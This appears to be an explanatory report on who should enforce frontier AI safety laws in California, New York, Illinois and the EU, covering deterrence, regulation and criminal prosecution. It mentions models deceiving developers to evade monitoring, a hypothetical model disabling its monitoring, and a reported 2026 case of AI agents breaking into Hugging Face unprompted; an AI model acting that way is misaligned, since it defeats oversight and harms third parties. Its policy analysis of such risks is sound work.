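# Who should enforce the law on frontier AI developers: prosecutors, regulators or security agencies

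## What frontier developers must do, and what enforcing a duty involves

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, now have laws that impose safety duties on these companies. The duties are similar across the four laws, but the enforcers vary much more and include an emergency-services office, a financial regulator, a state attorney general and the European Commission. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about which powers each kind of public body should have, because prosecutors, regulators and security agencies differ in what evidence they can get, how fast they move and what they can ultimately do to a company.

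The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. Europe sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for its heaviest duties, and its officials can also designate smaller models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

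Few companies meet either test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimated that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. They also think that computing power is a poor trigger for a law, partly because nobody has settled what to count. It is unclear, for example, whether the total includes the computing that generates synthetic training data, or a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier checkpoint. In any contested case, an enforcer must show that the law covers the company, and the numbers that would settle the point are in the company's own records.

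### Five kinds of duty

A large developer's central duty is to publish a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits "catastrophic risk", and then to follow it. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must address and leaves most of the answers to the company, but a company that violates its own framework breaks the law. An enforcer therefore judges a company's conduct against a document that the company wrote, and a vague framework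 is presumably harder to violate than a precise one. The company may also revise its framework, provided that it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Developers must also report incidents. A "critical safety incident" in the state laws is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
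- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a safety incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of New York's RAISE Act, allows 72 hours, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. (CSIS groups Illinois with California at 15 days, but the enrolled text sets the limit at 72 hours.) All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe the deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies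 can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for lesser harms.

A third obligation is to tell the truth. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk or how they manage it. The state laws excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. They also let a company redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what it publishes if it keeps the full version for five years. Large developers must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

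The laws differ most on outside checking. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for its top tier, to evaluate those models. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit by a firm that has no financial interest in the developer and whose fee does not depend on the result. California and New York only require developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. According to CSIS, legislators in both states included mandatory third-party checks in earlier versions of their bills but later removed them.

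The last kind of duty is to secure models or to halt a dangerous activity. Securing a model mainly means protecting its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The states instead require a company to describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights, and then to do what it described. A duty to halt is mostly absent. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

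### The separate jobs within enforcement

Once a duty is written into law, someone still has to notice breaches and decide what happens next. Enforcement is a series of jobs, each of which needs different staff and legal powers.

Enforcing a duty involves receiving information, which means running a secure channel for reports, reading them and recognizing the serious ones. It may also involve inspection, a routine check of a company's systems and records that requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. An investigation pursues a particular suspected breach, usually with power to compel documents and testimony. A judge or an official then has to decide whether the company broke the law. Two further steps are punishing the company and correcting the problem by ordering it to repair something or to stop.

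A legislature can give all of these jobs to one body or divide them among several. In New York, for example, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports, the attorney general can sue over a late report, and a court decides the case. Splitting the work brings in more kinds of expertise and separates the accuser from the judge, but a case can stall if the body that knows about a problem has no power to act on it.

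A legislature can also impose a duty without a penalty. All three state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would therefore have to report an incident, but would face no penalty under these laws if it did not.

### Criminal, civil and administrative enforcement

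Lawyers sort enforcement into three types, according to who decides, how strong the proof must be, what sanctions are available and whether the enforcer must show intent.

In a criminal case, a prosecutor brings charges and a court decides, in the United States often with a jury. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof in law. A convicted company can face fines and court supervision, and a convicted executive can go to prison. Prosecutors usually also have to prove a guilty state of mind, for instance that a manager knew about an incident and chose to hide it, though some regulatory offences require only proof of the act. None of the three state frontier laws makes a late report a crime, so a prosecutor would need to base charges on another offence, such as fraud or obstruction.

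In a civil case the government sues and a court decides, but the ordinary standard is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Courts can order a company to pay penalties or damages and can issue injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something, but they can't send anyone to prison for losing. Intent is often irrelevant to whether the company is liable, though it tends to matter to the size of the penalty. A third standard, "clear and convincing evidence", falls between the ordinary civil standard and the criminal one, and SB 53 uses it alongside the preponderance standard in a single provision. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a danger must show by a preponderance that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway,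 so the employer bears most of the risk when the evidence is uncertain.

In administrative enforcement, the agency decides the case, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to respond, and the company can then ask a court to review the decision. American agencies generally apply the preponderance standard in formal hearings. Their sanctions include fines, orders to change a practice and suspension of any licence the business needs. The New York office, for example, can fine a large developer $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file a statement of its identity, ownership and contacts. Many administrative offences require no proof of intent, but the European Commission can fine a developer under the EU AI Act only if the breach was intentional or negligent.

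American state attorneys general do not fit neatly into this scheme. An attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, and voters elect most of them. Under the frontier laws they bring civil suits. In some states they can also prosecute crimes, so the same office may choose between two standards of proof for the same facts. They also do some of a regulator's work. The Illinois attorney general will receive and review incident reports alongside the state's emergency agency, and California's must publish a yearly anonymized summary of warnings from employees. In a contested suit for penalties, an attorney general has to persuade a court, which an agency with its own fining power does not have to do at the outset.

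### A stolen model and a late report

In a hypothetical case, a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. It tells the authorities 40 days after the legal deadline.

The first difficulty is that the theft may not trigger a reporting deadline. Under the state definitions, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company whose most valuable model is stolen has no incident of that type to report if the thief does nothing visible with it. The European list has no such condition for a serious cybersecurity breach, the category that best fits stolen weights. To bring the case under California's deadline, suppose that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's network, that a patient was injured, and that the developer learned of the theft and the injury on the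 same day. The report was due in California on day 15 but arrives on day 55. It would be 52 days late under the New York or Illinois deadline and 50 days late under the five-day European deadline.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the report. To do this, it needs a secure channel and staff who can understand the report, but hardly any legal power. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to give the date on which the company found out, though the deadline runs from that date. From the required facts, an official could tell that the theft was about two months old but not whether the report was late. The office may pass the report to other state agencies, but SB 53 does not require it to.

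An inspector might have found the theft during those 55 days, but would have needed the right to examine access logs without prior suspicion and an engineer who could interpret them. SB 53 does not assign anyone to carry out such inspections.

An investigator has to establish when the company knew. The evidence is likely to be in security alerts, staff messages and perhaps an outside forensics firm's report, and a company facing a penalty has little reason to volunteer any of it. The investigator therefore needs the power to compel documents and testimony, and enough technical skill to notice what is missing. An employee who comes forward could make the investigation much shorter. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical incidents when they tell the attorney general about a violation of the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred.

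The attorney general then has to convince a court that three things are more likely than not: that the company is a large frontier developer, that the theft resulted in the injury, and that the report came too late. The company's motives are not part of the test. The link between theft and injury looks like the weakest point, since the company can argue that the attackers would have got into the hospital with some other tool. A criminal charge of deliberate concealment would be much harder to prove. A prosecutor would have to show beyond a reasonable doubt that somebody knew the relevant facts and held the report back, but the knowledge may have been split between an engineer who knew about the theft and a lawyer who knew about the hospital.

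If the attorney general wins, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, which is 0.02 percent of this company's revenue. That cap applies "per violation", but SB 53 does not specify whether each day of delay counts separately. The company might also have violated the law by ignoring the security practices in its own framework, or by assuring the public in the meantime that its safeguards were working, but each of those claims needs its own evidence.

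None of this fixes the security flaw the thieves used. Ordering a repair requires current knowledge of the company's systems and either a court injunction or an agency with the power to issue orders. SB 53 provides only money penalties for a late report. Its only provision on injunctions protects employees from retaliation, although the act leaves remedies under other laws in place. An order to the developer also won't recover the copied weights. Finding the thieves is a job for the police, or for an intelligence service if the thieves work for a foreign state.

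The same case would pass through different hands in each jurisdiction. In the table, "inspects" means routine checking without suspicion of a breach.

| Law | Receives incident reports | Inspects | Punishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody named | Attorney general, by civil suit |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Nobody named | Attorney general, by civil suit; the office itself for faulty disclosure statements |
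| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | Private auditor, yearly from 2028 | Attorney general, by civil suit; the agency itself for faulty disclosure statements |
| EU AI Act | AI Office of the European Commission; national authorities as appropriate | European Commission, through the AI Office | European Commission, by fine |

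## How to match an enforcement power to a public body

The four laws give similar jobs to different bodies, and three lines of research help judge those choices. Economists have worked out how large and how certain penalties must be to deter violations, and when the state should act before harm occurs rather than after. Sociologists and lawyers have studied how inspectors and companies deal with each other. Scholars of administrative law have asked what stops an agency from coming to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Most of this work predates frontier AI, so applying it here takes some guesswork.

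### How large a penalty has to be

Economists take their standard account of deterrence from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from their other options. He counted tax evasion and white-collar offences as crimes, as well as burglary, so his argument extends fairly naturally to companies.

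Suppose that a violation is worth g to a company, that the penalty is F, and that p is the probability that the company ends up paying it. If the company cares only about its average result, the penalty deters the violation only when

pF > g

Some illustrative figures show how deterrence depends on both the probability of punishment, p, and the size of the penalty. If p is 0.5, a penalty of $1 million, California's cap for a single violation, deters only violations worth less than $500,000. The EU sets its ceiling at 3 percent of turnover, which is $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. Even if p is only 0.1, a fine of that size deters violations worth up to $60 million. If a developer would gain $10 million by reporting an incident late, perhaps because it could close a funding round first, the $1 million penalty would not deter it even if punishment were certain. The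 $600 million fine would deter it at any probability above about 1.7 percent.

The probability p has at least two parts, the chance of discovering the violation and the chance of then proving it. If enforcers learn of 40 percent of concealed incidents and win half of the resulting cases, p is 0.2. Different bodies can improve different parts. An intelligence service might notice stolen weights in a foreign network, but its evidence may be too secret to use in court. A prosecutor with power to compel documents can prove more of the cases that come to light but may never hear about the others. A criminal charge also lowers p on the same facts, since the standard of proof is higher, although the threat of prison gives an executive much more to lose.

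Legislators may want to set a high fine and save money on investigators. Becker explained that catching and convicting offenders is expensive, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. If offenders care only about the average fine they can expect, the state can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and deter just as many of them at a lower cost. He suggested that this explained why punishments were severe and conviction rates low in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But he also reported studies of seven serious crimes across American states, which usually found that the likelihood of conviction mattered more than the severity of the sentence. Those studies concerned crimes like robbery and car theft, so they are weak evidence about how a software company behaves. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse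 to convict when the punishment seems excessive.

Attitudes to risk also affect how strongly a penalty deters. As Shavell (2002) explained in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, someone who is neutral about risk treats a 10 percent chance of a $100,000 liability as equivalent to losing $10,000 for certain. Someone who dislikes risk finds the gamble worse than the certain loss, so it deters them more. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they may be close to neutral. An executive can't diversify away the risk of prison, which is one argument for imposing some duties on executives personally.

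The formula leaves out several things that matter for frontier developers:

- Reputation. A public finding of dishonesty may cost a developer customers, investors and staff. If that loss is worth $50 million, a $1 million penalty with a p of 0.1 deters violations worth up to $5.1 million instead of $100,000.
- Court orders. An injunction can remove the gain itself, for instance by stopping the sale of a model, so the company no longer has the option of paying to continue.
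- Repeat dealings. A developer that misleads an agency this year has to face the same officials next year, and they may inspect it more often.
- Mistaken punishment. If a company that obeys the law still has a probability q of punishment, obeying also has an expected cost, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > g. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.2, the $1 million penalty deters only violations worth less than $300,000.

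Mistakes are a particular risk when the duty is vague. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2008) notes that when courts misjudge how careful someone was, people may take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found liable. An AI company could, for example, withhold a harmless model or overwhelm an agency with reports of trivial events.

A credible penalty can influence how much a company budgets for monitoring, training and legal advice. Critics of deterrence theory can fairly object that many violations are not decisions. An engineer may misread an alert, or a security team may not know that the law requires a report, and nobody compares the fine with the gain. Becker's model can still apply in such cases, because it does not require perfect knowledge or rapid calculation and the company sets its budget beforehand. This argument seems right for reporting deadlines, which a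 company can plan for, but it is less convincing for a failure that nobody in the industry foresaw.

### Acting before the harm or after it

Deterrence theory applies to rules that already exist, but a legislature must also choose when the state should step in. It can rely on liability, in which victims sue for compensation after an accident, or on regulation, in which the state sets requirements in advance and enforces them whether or not anyone gets hurt. The frontier laws are mostly regulation, even where an attorney general enforces them in court, because a company can violate its safety framework without injuring anybody.

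Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability lets a company choose its own precautions, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk better than the state does. Developers do seem to know more about their models than any official. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, that developers are in the best position to invent new safety practices, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. It therefore recommends that regulators begin with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them,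 urgently build up their own expertise, and write more specific rules over time. The state may still know some things that a developer doesn't. A spy agency may know more about who is trying to steal the developer's model weights, and an office that receives incident reports from every developer could notice a pattern that no single company can see.

The ability to pay matters because a company can't lose more than it has. In an example from Shavell (2002), an accident would cause losses of 100, and the company can choose between three levels of care. The last column below adds a case in which the company has only 50 to lose.

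| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Company's expected cost if it can pay 100 | Company's expected cost if it can pay only 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 10 |

A company that can pay in full chooses moderate care, which is also best for society. A company that can pay only 50 takes no care, because half of any loss would fall on other people. In this example, liability no longer leads the company to take moderate care once it can pay less than 60.

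The harm from a catastrophic AI incident could easily exceed what a developer can pay. Many large developers could pay for $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the state definition of catastrophic risk, but one whose annual revenue has only just passed $500 million might not be able to. Probably no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic. Insurance would help only up to the policy limit, and Shavell pointed out that it can weaken a company's incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is.

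A company may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm to it. If criminals use two or three models to plan an attack, the victims may never learn which model made the difference, and each developer can argue that the other models would have been enough. In theory a court could correct for this by raising damages. Under Shavell's rule, an injurer who faces liability with probability q for a harm h should pay damages of h/q. A developer that would escape liability three times out of four should pay four times the harm when it loses. But for a $10 billion loss that means damages of $40 billion, which again raises the problem that the developer may be unable to pay.

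Liability is cheaper than regulation in that its costs arise only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to pay its staff every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cited estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. Specialists who can evaluate frontier systems command high salaries, but the state would not need very many of them, because only a handful of American firms build such systems. Inspecting every restaurant in a country, by contrast, requires thousands of people.

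For the worst outcomes, the risk that developers could not pay for the harm or would escape liability strongly favours acting beforehand. The knowledge gap mainly affects how detailed the requirements should be. Shavell reached a similar conclusion in 1984 about serious hazards to health and the environment, for which he endorsed direct constraints on the activity. Lawsuits could still be useful for smaller harms that are easier to trace.

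This conclusion assumes a reasonably competent regulator. A real one might require an ineffective test, which every developer would then run instead of a better one. A court at least knows what happened when it judges whether the precautions were adequate. The case for regulation is that courts make mistakes too, and theirs are hard to predict. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argued that unpredictable lawsuits discourage innovation that would benefit society. In their model, the state can reduce that risk by gathering information in advance and setting safety standards. Complying with those standards reduces a company's liability and sometimes removes it. That is a good argument for clear standards when officials know enough to write them, but early in a technology's development they may not.

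### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator that finds a problem has to decide how severely to respond. In *Responsive Regulation*, first published in 1992, Ayres and Braithwaite (1995) argued that regulators should combine persuasion and punishment. They proposed a pyramid of responses, which a regulator climbs only if the company refuses to cooperate. A typical version has persuasion at its wide base, followed by a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence.

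The reasoning comes from the theory of repeated games. An honest company and a lenient regulator both benefit from cooperation, because the company spends less on lawyers and the regulator gets more safety for its budget. But the company could exploit the leniency to cheat, and the regulator could punish the company for problems it disclosed voluntarily. "Tit for tat" deals with both temptations. The regulator cooperates first, gets tougher when the company cheats, and forgives it when it returns to compliance. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* argues that the agencies that do this best are "Benign Big Guns", which can rely on persuasion because they have severe sanctions and a range of lesser ones.

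The pyramid needs a credible sanction at the top because a company considers what will happen if it refuses a request. Suppose an official asks a developer to fix a security flaw, the repair would cost $5 million, and the most severe sanction available is a $1 million penalty. The developer can save money by ignoring the official, waiting for the lawsuit and paying the penalty. If the official could instead obtain an order to stop selling a model that earns $10 million a day, an informal request would probably be enough.

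A severe sanction also has to be one that officials are willing to use. If hospitals and government departments rely on a model, few officials would switch it off over a late report, and the developer knows this. Intermediate sanctions therefore matter too. An agency might delay the release of the next model, bar the company from taking new customers, or require it to disable one dangerous feature.

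The powers in the enforcement pyramid can be split between bodies. A technical office could try to persuade companies to comply and refer those that refuse to an attorney general or prosecutor. This works only if the companies believe that the other body would take the case. If the attorney general's office has no staff who understand AI, or has other priorities, the technical office is in the same position as one with no sanctions.

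Gradual escalation is a poor fit for some catastrophic risks. Tit for tat only works if there is another round, and there may not be one after a company loses control of a dangerous model. A regulator also cannot respond to a violation it has not discovered. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) asked what the pyramid and its rivals could offer a regulator with practical difficulties of this kind. Their example was a government department that deployed its staff too inflexibly to adjust its inspections.

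Defenders can answer that a regulator need not always start at the bottom. It could correct a poorly drafted disclosure through a conversation and keep an emergency power for a model that is actively attacking other systems. This seems a sensible amendment, but it requires someone who can judge the seriousness of an incident within hours, a skill that isn't needed to send a warning letter. Braithwaite later narrowed his claim about big guns. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* draws on research finding that nonviolent resistance movements succeed twice as often as armed ones, and that a violent wing makes a peaceful movement less effective. It concludes that the "benign big gun" fails as a general theory of regulating social action. Since that research concerns violence, it gives little reason to reject fines or suspensions for companies.

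In a 2016 review of corporate crime deterrence, which Braithwaite cites on his web page on responsive regulation, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found more support for mixing several kinds of intervention than for relying on one. This fits the pyramid, but it doesn't show that regulators must apply the interventions in any particular order.

### How legal culture affects enforcement

Two bodies with identical powers may use them differently. *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's study of American inspectors in fields such as workplace safety, criticized officials who applied every rule literally, even where a violation posed no real danger. Companies responded by doing the minimum, contesting citations and sharing less information. Bardach and Kagan thought a good inspector uses discretion, and may overlook a trivial violation while persuading a manager to fix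 a serious hazard that no rule mentions.

Other researchers found that many inspectors already worked this way. Keith Hawkins followed English water-pollution officers for *Environment and Enforcement* (1984) and found that they spent most of their effort negotiating and treated prosecution as a last resort. By the time Baldwin and Black were writing, researchers had written extensively about how inspectors negotiate compliance once they arrive at a site. American enforcement has a reputation for being more combative, but Ayres and Braithwaite thought it was often ineffective.

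These habits could matter a great deal for incident reports. If an engineer at a frontier developer informally told an official that a model had disabled part of its monitoring during an internal test, the official's response would reasonably depend on what they had to achieve. An inspector in the negotiating tradition might ask for the logs and agree on a repair by Friday. A prosecutor would want to preserve the evidence and establish who knew what, and the company's lawyers would soon tell the engineer to stop talking. An intelligence officer might classify the report, which would protect the details from foreign spies but also keep them from other developers with the same flaw.

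A public body that relies on companies to volunteer information may lose that information if companies expect every disclosure to be used as evidence against them. But if disclosure gave complete immunity, a company could confess to serious misconduct and face no consequences. One compromise is to treat prompt reports leniently and punish concealment. The officials who receive reports and those who bring cases would need to agree on the terms beforehand.

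Culture can be an unreliable explanation, because it is easy to cite after the fact for whatever an agency did. A new director, a scandal or a better budget can also change an agency's culture and make a timid agency aggressive. And what looks like tactful negotiation may be weakness. The theory is still useful if it leads to testable predictions, such as how often an agency prosecutes after a warning, or how long it takes to complete a repair. Legislators can create a new power quickly, but they would need years to change how a large organization recruits, trains and promotes the people who use it. That seems a good reason to look at an agency's record before giving it a new job.

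### Independence, conflicting missions and overlap

Negotiation also gives an industry a chance to influence its regulator. Scholars call the result "capture", and Engstrom (2013) distinguished two versions. In the classic version, a rule costs a few companies a lot and benefits everyone else a little, so the companies organize and the public does not. In the newer version, called cognitive or cultural capture, officials come to think like the industry without anyone buying or threatening them.

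A body that enforces the law on frontier AI is vulnerable to capture by the developers for two reasons. A handful of rich companies have a great deal at stake, while the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is spread over everyone. Officials may also have to learn about the technology from the developers, recruit from them, and compete with their salaries. Hiring only people with no industry experience would reduce this danger, but they might not understand the developers' logs.

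The traditional way to protect an agency from industry pressure is to make it independent, usually by limiting the president's power to dismiss its leaders. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, considered this too narrow because industry can put pressure on an agency in many other ways. She identified five further design features that help to balance one-sided pressure. A steady income makes it harder for an industry's allies to deprive an agency of money, and a waiting period before officials can join a developer gives them less reason to please a future employer.

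Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, observed that the right structure for an agency depends on what it should be independent from. A body funded by fees from developers may be independent of legislators but dependent on the companies. A president cannot dismiss an elected attorney general, but the attorney general has to think about voters and donors. A defence agency may have little reason to fear an AI company's lobbyists, but it has a reason to keep the company's models available if it uses them in its own operations.

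Insulating an agency makes it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible for its mistakes. The US Supreme Court cited this concern in *Free Enterprise Fund* when it rejected a structure that put two layers of protection between the president and certain officials. A Virginia Law Review essay, *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*, quotes the Court's warning that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." Defenders of independence can reply that an agency free from daily political direction can still be required to publish its reasons, answer to legislators and defend its decisions in court. Those safeguards depend on good information. Nicholas Bagley argued in *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a response to Barkow, that good design does little for an agency that an industry has already captured. Politicians need both good information and the will to act to fix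 such an agency, and he expected that Congress might take a very long time to reform its structure.

Giving outsiders a role is another protection against capture. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to take part in regulation alongside the agency and the company. Courts can also expose a favour to industry when they review an agency's decisions, but a company with good lawyers can use that review to delay an order. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the federal law on agency procedure was quite spare when Congress passed it in 1946. Liberal lawyers pressed for intensive judicial review in the 1960s and 1970s, when they came to fear capture. Neither judges nor advocacy groups can scrutinize a decision properly if the evidence is classified.

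An agency may also have two missions that conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. A body responsible for both keeping a country ahead in AI and stopping unsafe models would face a similar conflict, and its leaders might well favour whichever goal their political superiors mention most. Giving the jobs to separate agencies reduces the conflict but doesn't end it, since someone higher up still has to choose when the two disagree.

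Splitting up jobs also produces overlaps. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi found that Congress often gives related duties to several agencies, and they treated coordination among them as a central task of modern government. An overlap can provide a backup. Suppose, for illustration, that two agencies each have an independent 30 percent chance of catching a violation. The chance that at least one catches it is 51 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is watching, and its own chance falls to 15 percent, their combined chance drops to about 28 percent, which is worse than one attentive agency.

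Some division of enforcement powers between agencies seems unavoidable for frontier AI. Freeman and Rossi were sceptical of mergers as a general solution, and a merger can put conflicting missions under one director. It also can't give a civilian regulator an intelligence service's sources, or let a security agency decide a criminal case. How well the division works will depend on how the agencies coordinate.

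### Criteria for judging a public body

These theories suggest seven criteria for judging any candidate. The criteria often conflict. For example, a body with access to secrets may be hard to challenge, and one that gives everyone a full hearing may be too slow to stop an attack. The weight given to each criterion should depend on the duty and on how bad a mistake in either direction would be.

- Technical knowledge: do its staff understand models, security logs and evaluations well enough to notice what a company has left out?
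- Access to secrets: can it obtain and protect trade secrets, model weights and intelligence, and can it use them as evidence?
- Speed: can it act within hours if a model is causing harm, or only after months of litigation?
- Power to halt: can it stop a dangerous activity itself, or get a court or another agency to do so in time?
- Independence: can it act against the wishes of developers, politicians and its own colleagues who want to use the technology?
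- Openness to challenge: can a company contest its orders before an independent judge, and can outsiders find out when it fails to act?
- Fit with the duty: do its usual methods suit the job, whether that is encouraging candid reports, checking security, proving deception or ordering a repair?

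## Criminal prosecution

A criminal case can lead to prison, but it usually requires proof of what particular people knew and wanted. That requirement is poorly suited to the incidents that caused the most alarm in 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into other companies' systems, apparently without being told to. Florida and Arizona have opened criminal investigations that involve OpenAI, but as of early December 2026 no American prosecutor seems to have charged a frontier developer.

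### The stages of a criminal case

A federal case often starts with a victim's complaint, an employee's tip or a news report, and the FBI needs fairly little evidence to open one. Prosecutors normally get a company's internal records through a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens that meets in secret and can issue subpoenas. The company must hand over its business records even if they incriminate it, because the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects only people. Its engineers can refuse to answer questions about their own conduct, so prosecutors sometimes give junior staff immunity in return for testimony about their superiors.

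A search warrant is quicker and more intrusive. A judge must find probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place, and investigators can then copy the company's servers before anyone can delete anything. At a frontier developer, they would want agent transcripts, security alerts and staff messages, and would need an expert with them to know which to copy.

Prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges, which Justice Department policy allows only if they believe the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict. For a company, they also consider how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether the company cooperated, how good its compliance programme was, and whether a civil or regulatory penalty would be enough. At least 12 grand jurors must approve a felony charge, but they only need to find probable cause, so an indictment is weak evidence that a conviction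 will follow.

If the case goes to trial, a jury has to be unanimous. The usual maximum fine for a company that commits a federal felony is $500,000, but a court can instead impose up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. If an intrusion cost its victims $40 million, the fine could reach $80 million, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation. The judge can also put the company on probation for up to five years and require it to change how it operates.

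Many large corporate cases end in a deal with prosecutors. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge, and the company usually admits the facts, pays money and accepts conditions for a few years. If prosecutors are satisfied at the end, they ask the court to dismiss the charge. Under a non-prosecution agreement, the company makes similar promises but prosecutors don't file a charge. Judges have little say over the terms of either kind of agreement.

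### How a company or its officers become guilty

Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal prosecutors have been able to convict a company for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be quite junior. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld a company's conviction for the conduct of a purchasing agent who had disobeyed instructions. Many states make it harder to convict a company of a serious crime by requiring proof that the board or a senior manager authorized or recklessly tolerated the offence.

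Knowledge is harder to attribute to a company when several people each have a piece of it, like the engineer and the lawyer in the stolen model example. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add up what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. But the offence also required willfulness, and combining what employees innocently knew doesn't show a decision to break the law. Other courts have been wary of adding up knowledge this way, so a prosecutor would much prefer to find one person who knew everything.

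Executives are normally guilty only if they took part in a crime or knowingly helped with it. *United States v. Park* (1975) is the main exception. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction without requiring proof that he intended the violation or took part in it. It was enough that he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the problem and failed to do so, although an executive who was powerless to do either would have a defence. Park was fined a total of $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences under the same doctrine for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

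*Park* would be of little use against an AI executive today. It applies to offences that require no guilty mind, such as certain violations of food and drug law, and the state frontier laws create no such offence. A legislature could make it an offence to leave model weights poorly secured and hold the responsible officer liable, which might lead chief executives to give security more attention. But nobody yet knows how to reliably stop a capable agent from misbehaving, while the problem in *Park*, rats in a warehouse, was one that companies know how to prevent. The doctrine therefore seems fairer for basic security and record-keeping than for failures of alignment.

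### When an AI agent breaks into a computer

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did something very like this to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Prosecutors could probably have charged a human who did the same, but when AI agents do it, it is difficult to identify a person or company with the intent the law requires.

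The agents' behaviour was plainly goal-directed. According to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would make them read like an indictment with a confession in it. The comparison illustrates the gap in the law. An employer answers for the crimes of its employees, whose states of mind courts recognize. A model is not a legal person, so courts can't convict it under current law, and prosecutors have no settled way to treat its goals as the company's intent.

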